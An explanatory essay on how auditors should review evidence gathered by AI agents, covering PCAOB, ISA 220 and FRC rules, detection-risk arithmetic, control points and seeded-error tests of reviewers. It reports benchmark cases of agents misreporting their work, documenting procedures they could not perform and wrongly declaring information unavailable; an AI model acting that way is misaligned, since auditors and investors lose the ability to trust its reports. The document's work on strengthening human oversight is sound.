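# Human Review of Audit Evidence Collected and Analysed by AI Agents

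## How audit work is checked, and what AI agents change

In a financial statement audit, an independent accounting firm gathers evidence about the accounts a company's managers have prepared and publishes an opinion on whether those accounts present the company's position fairly. Investors and lenders use that opinion because they cannot go through the company's books themselves. Much of the work is clerical, such as collecting invoices, contracts and bank statements, matching them to the amounts in the books and recording what matched. Firms have long given this work to their most junior staff and had more experienced auditors check it. They are now giving parts of it to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and choose at least some of those steps themselves. It is an open question how much of an agent's work a person must check.

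In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 1000*, which covers the auditor's general responsibilities, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The accounts may still contain errors too small to be material, and reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not certainty. Auditors can't be certain partly because they usually test a sample of transactions, and partly because a good forgery looks like a genuine document.

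A misstatement is material if it would probably have changed a reasonable investor's overall picture of the company. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires auditors to express this threshold as an amount of money before they start. For a company with a profit of $10 million, an auditor might choose $500,000. The auditor then sets a lower figure, the tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts such as revenue, so that smaller undetected or uncorrected errors are unlikely to add up to a material one.

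### Why a bank's evidence is usually stronger than the client's

Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires it to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Managers prepare the accounts that the auditor is testing, so a report from their own system can repeat an error in those accounts or help hide a fraud. A bank, by contrast, keeps its own record of the company's cash and ordinarily has no stake in the company's reported profit.

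The reliability of audit evidence depends on how it reaches the auditor as well as on its source. Information that a bank sends directly to the auditor is stronger evidence than a bank statement that the client forwards as a PDF, because the client has had the chance to alter the file. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of such files. They must find out how the company received and kept the information, and then either test whether the company changed it or test the company's controls over it. Collecting more weak evidence does not make up for its weakness, so ten internal reports cannot replace one bank statement. A bank statement is also limited to what the bank can observe. It shows that a customer paid, but is little evidence of when the goods left the warehouse.

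AI agents sometimes rely on a client's own records when they should use outside evidence. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave agents audit tasks built around invented companies and had auditors examine the errors. In some cases the agents had checked receivables, the money customers owe, against a cash receipts report that the client had prepared instead of a bank statement. The amounts in such a report may match the books, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

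### One sale, from the ledger to the partner

Huang and colleagues describe a standard test of revenue, in which the auditor traces a recorded sale to a customer order, an invoice and a shipping confirmation. Suppose a manufacturer whose year ends on 31 December has recorded a sale of $48,200 on 29 December. The auditor selects this sale and 24 others from the sales ledger, and a junior auditor obtains the three documents for it. The order is for 400 units at $120.50 each. The invoice has the same quantity and price, but the company wrote it, so it adds little evidence that the sale took place. The shipping record shows that 400 units left the warehouse on 3 January. If the customer takes control of the goods on shipment, the sale belongs to the next year and this year's revenue is $48,200 too high.

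The starting point determines what the test can find. An auditor who starts with the ledger and looks for supporting documents can find sales that never happened or that the company booked too early. To find sales that the company left out, the auditor has to start with shipping documents and look for the matching ledger entries, according to UWorld, a publisher of exam-preparation material.

The junior writes up the result in a workpaper, the document that records an audit procedure, the evidence examined and the conclusion reached. In it, the junior identifies the 25 sales, notes what agreed and what did not, and states what the result means for revenue. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did and found.

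Review, a person's examination of finished work, then happens in layers. A senior auditor typically reads the junior's workpaper closely and sends back questions. A manager reviews the revenue work as a whole, and the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit, concentrates on the judgements that could change the opinion. Together these people form the engagement team. Review is one part of supervision, the wider legal duty that also covers instructing staff and having them raise problems. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and on what date, but does not prescribe these grades of reviewer. The supervisors must finish their reviews before the firm releases its report.

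Huang and colleagues note that reviewers in audit firms use judgement about what to examine and do not reperform every procedure or check every cell. The manager relies on the senior having read the workpaper properly, and the senior relies on the junior having opened the shipping record.

### What a missed error does to audit risk

Auditors have a simple model for the chance that all this fails. Audit risk is the risk of giving a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong, and textbooks write it as a product:

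audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material error before anyone checks it. Revenue at a company with a year-end sales target is an obvious example. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks let the error through, for example because no clerk compares the shipping date with the date of the sale. Multiplying the two gives the risk of material misstatement, which is the risk before the audit that the accounts contain an error large enough to matter to their users. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* describes audit risk only as "a function of" these risks, without specifying multiplication, and auditors mostly assess them in words such as high or low. The formula is still useful for seeing whether a change raises or lowers risk.

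If inherent risk is 80% and control risk is 50%, the risk of material misstatement is 40%. If the auditor's procedures would miss such a misstatement one time in ten, audit risk is 4%. Inherent and control risk belong to the company, so an AI agent's mistakes in the audit work affect only detection risk. According to the PCAOB, detection risk depends on both how effective a procedure is and how well the auditor applies it. An agent that copies the invoice date into the shipping date column has misapplied an effective procedure, and the error hides the January shipment.

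Let *d* be the chance that the procedure fails even when somebody performs it correctly, *m* the share of the remaining misstatements that the agent overlooks, and *r* the share of those that a reviewer recovers. Then:

detection risk = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *m* × (1 − *r*)

If *d* is 10%, the agent overlooks one in five and nobody reviews its work, detection risk rises from 10% to 28% and audit risk from 4% to about 11%. If a reviewer recovers half of what the agent overlooked, audit risk falls to 7.6%, still nearly double the starting point. These inputs are invented, and real values for *m* and *r* have to come from tests of agents and of reviewers.

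One sale of $48,200 is far below the $500,000 in the example, but auditors project the errors they find in a sample to all the sales they did not test. Missing an error in that one sale can therefore lower their estimate of the total error by much more than $48,200. An agent that reports a mismatch where none exists does less harm, since it mostly wastes an auditor's time.

An agent might test every sale where a junior tests 25, which removes the risk that the sample is unrepresentative. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, partly accepts this reasoning. Under its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), a firm may tolerate more faulty outputs from a tool if it expects the remaining audit risk to be lower than with the alternatives. The FRC also cautions that evidence on each item may be less conclusive when a tool covers a whole population.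 The risk also depends on whether the agent's errors are random or repeated. Random misses across thousands of sales would leave most of a widespread error visible, but the same misreading on every sale could hide all of it.

### The same test with an agent

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists matching documents to a sample among the current and potential uses of AI. An agent for the sales test would typically be built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, with other software to fetch files, read scanned pages and do arithmetic. A human in the loop is a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it is in use. After setting the task, that person steps in at control points, defined moments when the agent stops or presents its work for a human decision. Designers can set a control point to trigger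 when a certain result is ready, when the agent is about to take a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity. In the sales test, a person could step in at five points.

1. Setting the task. Somebody tells the agent what to test and what counts as evidence. "Match each sale to its invoice" would be a poor instruction, because the agent could match all 25 without establishing that any goods left the warehouse. Where the firm's designers have fixed the instructions in advance, this decision is theirs and the audit team may never see it.

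2. Approving a data request. The agent finds no shipping record for four sales and proposes to ask the client for them. An auditor can approve the request, go to the freight carrier for stronger evidence, or notice that the records are already in the files. The last possibility is a practical one: Huang and colleagues report a case in which an agent looked at a shipping schedule that lacked the necessary detail and concluded that the detail was unavailable, although the full shipping log contained it.

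3. Checking an intermediate result. Before it compares anything, the agent draws up a table of the customers, quantities, prices and dates it has read from the documents. A person who holds a few rows against the originals will see that the shipping dates are really invoice dates. At this stage the mistake costs one rerun. Left alone, it turns into a set of false matches and then a wrong conclusion about revenue, a process the FRC calls amplification.

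4. Deciding an escalated item. Escalation is the passing of a doubtful item from an agent to a person. The customer ordered 400 units, the carrier's record shows 380, and the agent asks an auditor whether to treat the sale as an exception. In the FRC's worked example of a contract-review tool, a person intervenes during the run only when the tool escalates something. The weakness of relying on this is that a confident mistake never reaches anyone. Huang and colleagues found agents that lacked the information a procedure required and documented the work anyway with whatever they had, when they should have recorded that they could not perform it as designed.

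5. Reviewing the finished workpaper. The senior, the manager and the partner read it much as they would read a junior's. It may be harder going, since the agents in *FinancialAuditBench* tended to write at length about how they had reached an answer and were less clear about what the evidence showed.

Runtime oversight is examining or authorising the agent's intermediate steps while it works, as at the second, third and fourth places. The FRC distinguishes this from review, which concerns the final output.

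With an AI agent doing the work, there is no longer a junior who has opened every document. Unless someone uses one of the earlier control points, the senior may be the first person to look at the evidence for the sale, and seniors are used to reading workpapers whose preparer has already done so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this worse, and a tidy table with 25 ticks encourages it. The FRC warns of this bias both in decisions at control points and in review of the final output.

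### Where to look, how often, and how well

A firm that runs the test this way has to decide at which stages a person must review the work. A reviewer who checks the intermediate table can catch a misread date early, but cannot tell whether the final conclusion follows from the evidence. A reviewer can judge that from the finished workpaper, but only by going back to the documents.

How much to check is a separate decision. The person at the third place could compare all 25 rows with the originals, or five, or only the sales from the last week of December. The choice depends on how reliable the agent is. Firms learn something about an agent's reliability through certification, in which they test and approve a tool for a stated use before audit teams rely on it. Published tests of agents provide another measure, the strict pass rate, which is the share of attempts in which an agent's workpaper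 meets every criterion on the grading list.

Two measures help show whether a review was good enough. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds, and the residual error rate is the share of the work that is still wrong after review. (Detection risk is a separate term that describes the whole audit.) If an agent gets 10 of 100 sales wrong, and a reviewer who checks all 100 finds and corrects six of the errors, the detection rate is 60% and the residual error rate is 4%. If the same reviewer checks only half of the sales, chosen at random, they would be expected to find three errors, leaving a residual error rate of 7%.

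In a live audit, nobody knows how many errors there were to begin with. The file shows a reviewer's name and a date, which look the same whether the reviewer opened every shipping record or scrolled through the table in half a minute. One way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to use a seeded error, a known error placed in the work on purpose. A firm could take a copy of the sales workpaper, change the shipping date on one row from 3 January to 29 December, and see whether the reviewer questions it.

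## What auditing standards require, and whether an agent counts as staff

The rules on checking audit work predate AI agents and were written with human assistants in mind. The main American standard is the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, on supervising an audit. The engagement partner is responsible for supervising everyone on the team and may ask other team members to help. Anyone who supervises has three duties.

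1. Inform. Supervisors tell team members the objective of each procedure, its nature, timing and extent, and anything about the company that could affect it. For the year-end sales test, a junior should learn that the aim is to find sales booked too early, that the sample is 25 sales, and that the managers have a revenue target to meet.

2. Have issues raised. Supervisors direct team members to bring them significant accounting and auditing issues. Each member also has a responsibility of their own to speak up about disagreements or concerns they think significant to the accounts or the audit report, however these arose.

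3. Review. Supervisors evaluate whether the team member performed and documented the work, whether the procedure achieved its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion.

A workpaper can pass one part of the review and fail another. A junior who neatly records all 25 invoices but never looks at a shipping record has performed and documented some work, but the test has not achieved its objective. Another junior might correctly record the shipment of 3 January and still conclude that December revenue is right, which contradicts the results. A reviewer who checks only that every cell has an entry would pass both workpapers.

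According to the PCAOB, the partner can delegate much of the reviewing but must personally review enough of the file to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned, made appropriate significant judgements, and dealt properly with significant findings and with the issues people raised. The partner must also determine that sufficient appropriate evidence supports the audit report and that the team identified and passed on whatever the law or professional rules require it to communicate. The partner should also read the documents that go to the engagement quality reviewer, a person outside the team who evaluates its main judgements. The partner need not open the sales workpaper unless it contains a significant finding or bears on a significant judgement. A late shipment that the preparer missed would not appear as a finding, so the partner may never see that row.

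The necessary amount of supervision depends on the company's nature, including its size and complexity; the work each person has to do; the risks of material misstatement; and each person's "knowledge, skill, and ability". Supervision should be in proportion to the risks. A reviewer would therefore check year-end revenue more closely than prepaid insurance, and a first-year's work more closely than a third-year's. These factors don't determine how many items to check, so one firm could check five of the 25 rows and another all 25, and each could argue that it had complied.

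### The international standard and the rules for private companies

Many other countries base their rules on the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its ISA 220 (Revised) covers managing quality on an individual audit. The Philippine standard-setter, the Auditing and Assurance Standards Council (AASC), adopted it without rewriting it, so the AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021) contains the full international text.

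ISA 220 divides the partner's task into direction, supervision and review. Direction is close to the PCAOB's duty to inform. Supervision in this narrower sense means tracking progress, dealing with problems and coaching, and review means considering the resulting work. The partner must determine that the nature, timing and extent of all three suit the circumstances of the audit and the resources the firm has provided. Those resources include software, so the partner has a reason to adjust the review to an agent's strengths and weaknesses even if the agent is not a member of the team.

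The international standard, ISA 220, has more detail on the timing of review than AS 1201, which sets a final deadline. Under ISA 220, the partner reviews documentation at appropriate points during the audit. The AASC text gives the example of a firm policy under which supervisors review interim work while the team is doing it, so that they can correct mistakes in time. The same reasoning favours checking an agent's table of extracted dates before the agent draws conclusions from them. ISA 220 leaves the amount of review as open as AS 1201 does. The partner need not review all the documentation, and a firm may provide for review of every workpaper or only selected ones.

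ISA 220 defines the engagement team as the partners and staff performing the audit, plus "any other individuals who perform audit procedures". It excludes external experts and the client's internal auditors. *Introduction to ISA 220 (Revised)* explains that the definition is broad because anyone who performs audit procedures should be properly directed, supervised and reviewed, whatever their location or relationship to the firm. The team therefore includes staff at service delivery centres (offices that do repetitive tasks for many audits) and an employee of another firm who attends a stock count.

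Technology is classed separately from people, as one of three kinds of resource. The third is intellectual resources, such as audit methods and templates. The partner must determine that the resources are sufficient and appropriate, and take responsibility for using them appropriately. The partner may ordinarily depend on the firm's programmes for developing, implementing and maintaining the technology it has approved. The standard also warns that overreliance on automated tools may lead a team to stop assessing evidence critically, and it lists automation bias among the biases that impede scepticism.

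American audits of unlisted companies follow a third standard, the Auditing Standards Board's *Quality Management for an Engagement* (Statement on Auditing Standards 146, 2022). It keeps ISA 220's structure and almost the same definition of the team. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so a company with a calendar financial year is first audited under it for 2026.

### Carrying the duties over to an agent

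When an agent does the sales test, the partner fulfils the duty to inform through a written task specification, which states the objective, the acceptable sources, what counts as a match and what to do when a document is missing. The agent has only this specification and the files it can reach, so somebody has to write down what a junior would learn by asking questions or hear over lunch, such as that the warehouse closed between Christmas and New Year. If the firm's central designers wrote the specification, the partner still has the duty to inform but depends on their wording to fulfil it. The partner can still supply facts about the company, and can decline to use the agent where the fixed instructions don't suit that company.

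With an agent, escalation rules take the place of staff raising issues. A designer can make the agent stop when quantities differ or when it cannot find a shipping record, but such rules cover only the problems the designer foresaw. Human staff also have a duty to voice disagreement, which covers problems nobody foresaw. A junior who finds the sales director's explanation implausible has to speak up even if no instruction mentions sales directors, and the firm can discipline one who keeps quiet. An agent can list doubts on request, and some may be useful. But its silence is weaker evidence than a junior's that nothing is wrong, particularly because agents often close items they should leave open. A reviewer therefore has to look at some of the items the agent did not escalate.

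The first part of the review, whether the preparer performed the work, also changes. A junior who initials a workpaper is claiming to have done the work, and a false claim would be misconduct. For an agent, the reviewer needs a record of the files it opened and the values it took from them. A fluent description of the procedure is not enough, because a language model can generate one whether or not the procedure took place. The other two parts, whether the test achieved its objective and whether the results support the conclusion, stay almost the same because they depend on the evidence, whoever assembled it.

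Knowledge, skill and ability is the factor that fits agents worst. Supervisors judge people by their qualifications and past work, which are reasonable guides because human skill carries over from one audit to the next. Somebody who can read a carrier's delivery record at one client can usually read one at another. An agent's success with clean, typed invoices is a poorer guide to its results on scanned delivery notes with handwritten dates. For an agent, the closest equivalent to ability is tested performance on the same task, with similar documents and the same version of the system.

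An example in ISA 220 shows why an agent's version matters. The AASC text allows for lighter supervision and a less detailed review when the person who tested an information system last year tests it again and the system has not changed much. A firm might want to apply this to an agent that did well last year. But if the supplier has since replaced the underlying model, last year's results came from a different one, even though the name on the workpaper is the same.

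ISA 220 also refers to a rule that firms plan for more experienced team members to review the work of less experienced ones. An agent has no years of service to compare with a reviewer's, so a workable substitute is to require a reviewer who could have done the task unaided. This would rule out a first-year auditor who has never traced a sale to a shipping record.

### Five existing models

Auditing standards contain rules for work from outside the partner's own staff. The table compares five models that a firm could apply to an agent. The row on internal auditors covers direct assistance, in which the client's internal auditors carry out procedures for the external auditor.

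| Model for the agent | What someone must check | Who checks | Where the model fails for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior staff (AS 1201.05–.06) | Performance and documentation of the work, achievement of its objective, support for the conclusion | The partner and team members who help supervise; the partner personally reviews significant matters | No personal duty to disagree; only testing shows ability |
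| Auditor's own specialist (AS 1201, Appendix C) | The specialist's report, its agreement with the assigned work, and its consistency with the work done and other evidence | The partner and team members who help supervise | Covers only a person, with skill in a field other than accounting or auditing |
| Other audit firm (AS 1201.07–.15) | Planned procedures, a written affirmation of compliance, specified documentation | The lead auditor, who may take account of another firm's review in a multi-tiered audit | An agent's affirmation has no accountable person behind it |
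| Internal auditors giving direct assistance (ISA 610) | Sufficient appropriate evidence on the work they performed | The external auditor | The rules address people whom the client employs |
| Tool (ISA 220, technological resources) | Suitability for the audit and appropriate use | The firm approves it; the partner answers for its use on the audit | Approval in advance does not cover the steps an agent chooses later |

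The specialist model fits an agent poorly, even though an agent has a technical ability that the team may lack. Matching invoices is ordinary audit work, and the PCAOB excludes people with specialised skill in information technology from this appendix. Parts of the appendix are still worth copying. The auditor and the specialist agree in advance who will test the company's data and who will evaluate the methods, which a task specification can easily leave vague. The appendix also gives examples of problems that ordinarily call for more work, including departures from the auditor's instructions, findings that conflict with other evidence, and data for which the specialist had no reasonable basis. A senior could check an agent's workpaper for the same problems.

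The rules for other audit firms are the most detailed, and they require checks before and after the work. The lead auditor tells the other firm in writing the scope of the work, the relevant risks of material misstatement and the tolerable misstatement. It then reviews a written description of the planned procedures and decides whether to change them. After the work, it obtains a written affirmation that the other firm followed the instructions, or an explanation of where it did not, and reviews documents it selects. As the need for supervision rises, the lead auditor may have to determine the procedures itself.

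For an agent, this would mean that an auditor approves its plan before it opens any files and, for a high-risk account, writes the plan. The agent's affirmation that it followed instructions would be worth little because, unlike another firm's, it isn't backed by professionals who can lose their licences.

In an audit with several tiers, one outside firm may supervise another. The lead auditor evaluates that supervision and considers the supervising firm's review when deciding how much of the other firm's work, "if any", to review itself. This is a weak precedent for having one agent check another and skipping the human review. To evaluate the supervision, the audit firm would have to measure how many errors the checking agent catches, and two agents running on the same underlying model may misread the same date in the same way. The precedent fits better where people at a central office review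 the agents' output and the audit team relies partly on their review. Under ISA 220, those people would be members of the engagement team if they perform audit procedures, so the partner would have to supervise them too.

ISA 220 excludes internal auditors from the engagement team, but ISA 610, the standard on using their work, still requires the external auditor to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence on what they did. ISA 610 also limits the use of direct assistance from internal auditors, and some laws prohibit it. A standard-setter could likewise keep agents outside the team, require people to check their work, and bar agents from some tasks.

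### Tool or staff

As the standards are now worded, an agent is a tool, not a member of the engagement team. ISA 220 and Statement 146 define the team in terms of individuals. Team members must exercise professional scepticism and follow ethical rules, including those on independence from the client, and the partner must make sure they know those rules. These duties make sense only for people, because an agent cannot have a financial interest in the client or a career at risk.

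An agent also seems to meet the PCAOB's definition of a "tool". In *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), the term covers specialised software that auditors use to examine, sort, filter and analyse transactions and evidence, or that otherwise generates information to aid their judgement. The definition does not settle how to classify an agent, because the PCAOB wrote it for that document, which concerns data analytics, and expressly left out matters specific to artificial intelligence.

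The argument for treating an agent as staff is that it performs audit procedures, which is how ISA 220 identifies team members. The standard's examples of procedures include inspection and recalculation. A spreadsheet recalculates an amount using a formula the auditor chose, but an agent may choose which documents to open, accept a packing list in place of the carrier's record, and draft the conclusion. The IAASB made the definition broad so that everyone who performs procedures would be supervised. If an agent performs them but falls outside the definition, some audit work could again escape review.

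That result follows only if no person takes on the agent's output as their own work. Treating the agent as a tool makes the auditor who runs it the preparer of the workpaper, and the supervision rules apply to that auditor. Calling the agent staff could reduce the number of people who look at the evidence, although the label sounds stricter. Suppose a first-year auditor runs the agent on the 25 sales. If the agent is a tool, the first-year is the preparer and is responsible for all 25 results, and a senior reviews them. If the agent is staff, the firm could call the agent the preparer and the first-year the reviewer, and leave the senior out of the detailed work.

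Treating the agent as a tool also has a weakness. The partner may ordinarily depend on the firm's approval of a tool, but that approval is based on how the agent did in testing and can't establish whether it opened the right record on this audit. A preparer who knows the firm has approved the agent may feel little need to open the shipping records. Under the supervision factors, the senior would then consider the first-year's ability, even though most of the errors are likely to come from the agent.

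The safest arrangement treats the agent partly as a tool and partly as staff. The person who runs the agent signs as preparer and is as responsible for the workpaper's content as if they had compiled it by hand. The reviewer sets the depth of review by both the agent's tested performance and the preparer's experience. None of the three standards forbids this arrangement or explicitly requires it. A firm that treats its approval of the tool as the main check could cite the text on technological resources in support.

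Even under that text, the partner's reliance has limits. ISA 220 permits a team to rely on the firm's policies unless the team's own experience, or information from elsewhere, suggests that those policies will not work on this audit. If the senior finds three misread shipping dates among the 25 sales, the partner can no longer rely on the firm's approval for this test. The partner must address the problem on this audit and tell the firm, since other teams may be using the same agent.

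### What the amended evidence rules add

The PCAOB's 2024 amendments to AS 1105 and AS 2301 concern technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse information in electronic form. They govern the evidence, so they matter whether or not the agent counts as staff.

A test of details examines individual items, such as the 25 sales. Under the amended AS 2301, the auditor must apply procedures suited to the test's objective to every item selected. If an agent examines 23 sales and reports that the other two look similar, the test is incomplete. However, this rule covers the original test and does not require a person to repeat all 25.

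The amendments also cover the exceptions that software flags. The PCAOB noted that analysing a whole population may return dozens or even hundreds of items, such as sales whose shipping date differs from the invoice date. When investigating such items, the auditor should, among other things, determine whether they indicate misstatements or deficiencies in the company's internal controls. An agent could sort 300 mismatches by probable cause and save days of work. The investigation would still be part of the audit's response to risk, so a person supervising it needs some basis for accepting the agent's sorting.

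An auditor who selects particular items for testing also has to consider the items left out. If the agent examines only sales from the last week of December, the auditor should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in the remaining sales. If there is, the auditor has to test for that too.

AS 1105 now also specifies that an auditor who uses a procedure for more than one purpose should achieve each purpose. For example, an agent that scans every sale for unusual customers helps to assess risk, but it does not test whether the sales took place unless it also examines suitable evidence of that.

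The same amendments include a rule on electronic files that a client receives from outside sources and passes to the auditor. The rule covers much of what an agent would read, and the PCAOB's examples are cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. If the client has altered a shipping record, an agent can copy it perfectly and still reach the wrong answer, and so can a reviewer who compares the agent's table with the same file. The PCAOB has since explained that the rule scales with risk and does not prescribe the nature, timing or extent of procedures, so, like the supervision standard, it leaves the auditor to decide how much to check.

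### The ethics code

Accountants also follow a code of ethics, and the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) issues the international one. IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* applies to the use of any technology and, as far as possible, to future technologies, so it covers agents. In its draft of the revisions, IESBA proposed factors for accountants to consider when deciding whether relying on or using a technology's output is reasonable or appropriate for the intended purpose. Two professional bodies, ACCA and CA ANZ (2022), supported the proposal. They thought the code's existing principles were already robust enough for the ethical problems that technology creates.

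Under a test tied to the intended purpose, an accountant would have to assess each use of an agent separately rather than approve the agent in general. The same agent might be good enough to gather shipping records, where a missing file is easy to notice, but not good enough to decide that a packing list proves delivery.

The code treats reliance on other people differently. For accountants who intend to use the work of others, *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* lists factors that include the other person's reputation and expertise, and whether that person is subject to professional and ethics standards. An agent is not subject to such standards, which supports classifying its work as the output of technology and removes one of the usual reasons for trusting a colleague's work without repeating it.

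### Who is accountable

The engagement partner is accountable under all five models. According to the PCAOB, help from other team members with supervision does not replace or reduce the partner's responsibility. ISA 220 makes the partner "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for compliance with its requirements. The Auditing Standards Board adds that the partner can take into account the outcome of reviews by others, so the partner can rely on a senior's work without passing the responsibility to the senior. An agent cannot take on any of that responsibility. A contract with the software's supplier might help the firm recover money after a failure, but it would not change what the partner had to do before signing the audit report.

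The firm has its own duty to run a system of quality management that gives reasonable assurance that its audits meet the standards. Its choices can make the partner's duty harder to fulfil. Suppose a firm buys an agent to cut the hours on each audit, and the budget leaves the senior 20 minutes to review the revenue work. Under ISA 220, the partner must determine that the team has the competence, including enough time, to do the audit, and the firm's financial priorities do not override that responsibility. The partner would have to ask for more time or people. If the firm refused, the options in the AASC text include changing the plan for review, discussing a later reporting deadline with the client, and following the firm's procedures for withdrawing from the audit.

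Before dating the report, the partner must also determine that they were involved enough to assess the team's significant judgements and conclusions. If revenue is one of the main risks, the partner would find this hard to determine knowing only that the firm had approved the agent and that a senior had signed the workpaper.

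## What regulators' guidance says about where to place human checks

The binding standards leave the amount of checking to the auditor's judgement. Regulators have begun to advise on that judgement when an AI system has done the work, and the FRC has given the most detail. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) is for the central teams that build a firm's AI tools and audit methods, so many of the decisions it covers are made before any audit team uses the tool.

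The FRC issued its guidance to set out emerging good practice, not to respond to failures it had found, according to GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*. The guidance did not change the human auditor's accountability, as ACCA explained in *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*.

### Three risks and who can catch them

The FRC considers only risks to audit quality, which it divides into deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology. It leaves out other risks, such as cyberattacks or auditors losing their skills.

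Deficient output is wrong, incomplete or unfit for its purpose. A language model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. People also cause deficient output. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and its outdated facts lead the tool to prioritise the wrong matters. Long tasks create a further risk for agents because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The system therefore condenses earlier material, which can change the goal. In the sales test, "find sales that belong to next year" might be shortened to "match sales to documents", and the agent would then carefully carry out the wrong test.

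Misuse of output means that the auditor drew the wrong conclusion from correct output. The FRC describes a tool that searches contracts for leases and summarises the clauses it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of each whole contract may not look for other obligations that the company should have recorded.

A non-compliant methodology is a fault in the firm's own instructions, so the audit would fall short of the standards even if the tool worked and everyone used it as instructed. For example, a firm might let a quick scan of every sale replace close testing of a sample, and overestimate what the scan proves about any single sale.

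A reviewer can find a deficient output by comparing it with the source documents. This comparison will not reveal misuse of an output that agrees with the documents, so another member of the team has to look at what the auditor concluded from it. Reviewers on the audit are also unlikely to notice a faulty methodology, since they are following it themselves. The FRC's remedy is to involve the firm's methodology specialists throughout the tool's development and to check the method against auditing standards during certification.

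### Trading review against testing

The FRC groups the ways to reduce the risk of deficient output into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

Designers can split a task into steps so that a person or a second model can check each result. They can also add fixed rules, such as requiring the system to reject any output without a cited source and to ask permission before certain actions.

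The FRC suggests that certification tests include ordinary cases, unusual cases, a diverse range of cases, and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Firms that buy a language model usually can't examine its training data or internal logic, so these test results may matter more than they would for other software. Firms may certify the tool again after a significant update or if problems appear.

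A firm's education and governance measures can include training auditors on the tool's known faults, limiting the tasks they use it for, and deciding whether they may write their own prompts (the instructions given to the model).

The FRC's central claim is that more of one kind of protection can justify less of another. If a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, reviewers may be able to check less. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a weaker guide to what the tool will do on a particular audit, so reviewers may need to check more.

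A firm may also make the opposite trade and certify a less accurate tool if it requires a thorough review. It may then count the same protection twice. Suppose testing shows that an agent gets 8% of rows wrong, and the firm certifies it because reviewers will check every row and find three-quarters of the errors. That would leave 2% wrong. A year later, the firm halves the number of rows reviewers check because the agent is certified. Now 5% are wrong after review, although neither the agent nor its certificate has changed.

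The FRC sets no acceptable error rate and no firm minimum for human review, though it comes close to a minimum when it writes that some activity from each category "may be appropriate for all tools and use cases". A larger gap is that the FRC describes no test of the people who check a tool's output, whereas a firm can measure the tool's own errors during certification. One reason the FRC gives for prescribing how teams use a tool is that reviewers may not reliably find its errors, and a firm cannot apply that factor without knowing how many errors its reviewers find.

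### How much to review, who should do it, and when to step in

Under the FRC's approach, the extent of review depends on the risk of deficient output that remains after the other protections, how far review could reduce that risk, and the harm to the audit if nobody notices an error. Suppose the agent in the sales test reads typed invoices almost perfectly but makes more errors on handwritten delivery notes. A reviewer would then check the handwritten notes first, because errors are easy to see when compared with the original. The reviewer would give priority to notes from the last days of December, where an error could move revenue into the wrong year.

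Reviewers should evaluate whether the output is complete, accurate, consistent and suitable for its intended use, and whether it fits what they know about the company. The FRC suggests that reviewers may form their own view and compare it with the tool's. For an AI-generated list of audit risks, this could mean identifying the risks themselves. The FRC does not specify whether they should do so before reading the tool's list. Doing it beforehand would be safer, because reading the list first may make it harder to think of risks the tool missed.

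The choice of reviewer depends on the errors the tool is likely to make. General audit and accounting knowledge may be enough for some tools, while others need a specialist. Knowing the relevant part of the audit can also help. The FRC does not tie the choice to a staff grade. A senior who knows how the client's warehouse records shipments may therefore review shipping dates better than a manager who has never worked on that audit.

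The firm chooses control points by similar reasoning, considering the tool's main kinds of error, how far a person could prevent them by stepping in, and the harm if they go unnoticed. Testing the parts of the system separately can show where to step in. If the agent misreads 6% of dates but gets only 1% of comparisons wrong, the best place for a check is right after it reads the dates.

Adding control points does not always improve the output. The FRC lists poor decisions at control points as a cause of deficient output, for example when the auditor misunderstands the task or trusts the machine too readily. An auditor who has to approve 50 routine requests may stop reading them and miss an important one.

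### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

The FRC illustrates these choices with two tools at a hypothetical firm, and cautions that its designs may not be the best or only ones. One tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, which auditors read to learn about matters that could affect the accounts, such as lawsuits or planned closures.

The firm takes several precautions against omissions, distortions and inventions. The tool first divides the minutes into numbered passages so it can cite a source for each part of the summary. The model then summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across all the meetings, and combines the results. Specialists wrote the prompts and used them to instruct the model to include a matter if its relevance is uncertain. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and refines the prompts when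 it finds faults.

The auditor must still read the minutes and use them to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. If a point in the summary conflicts with what the auditor knew about the company, or affects the risk assessment, the auditor examines the cited passages more closely. The tool helps by directing the auditor's attention, and it may pick up a connection between meetings that the auditor would have missed.

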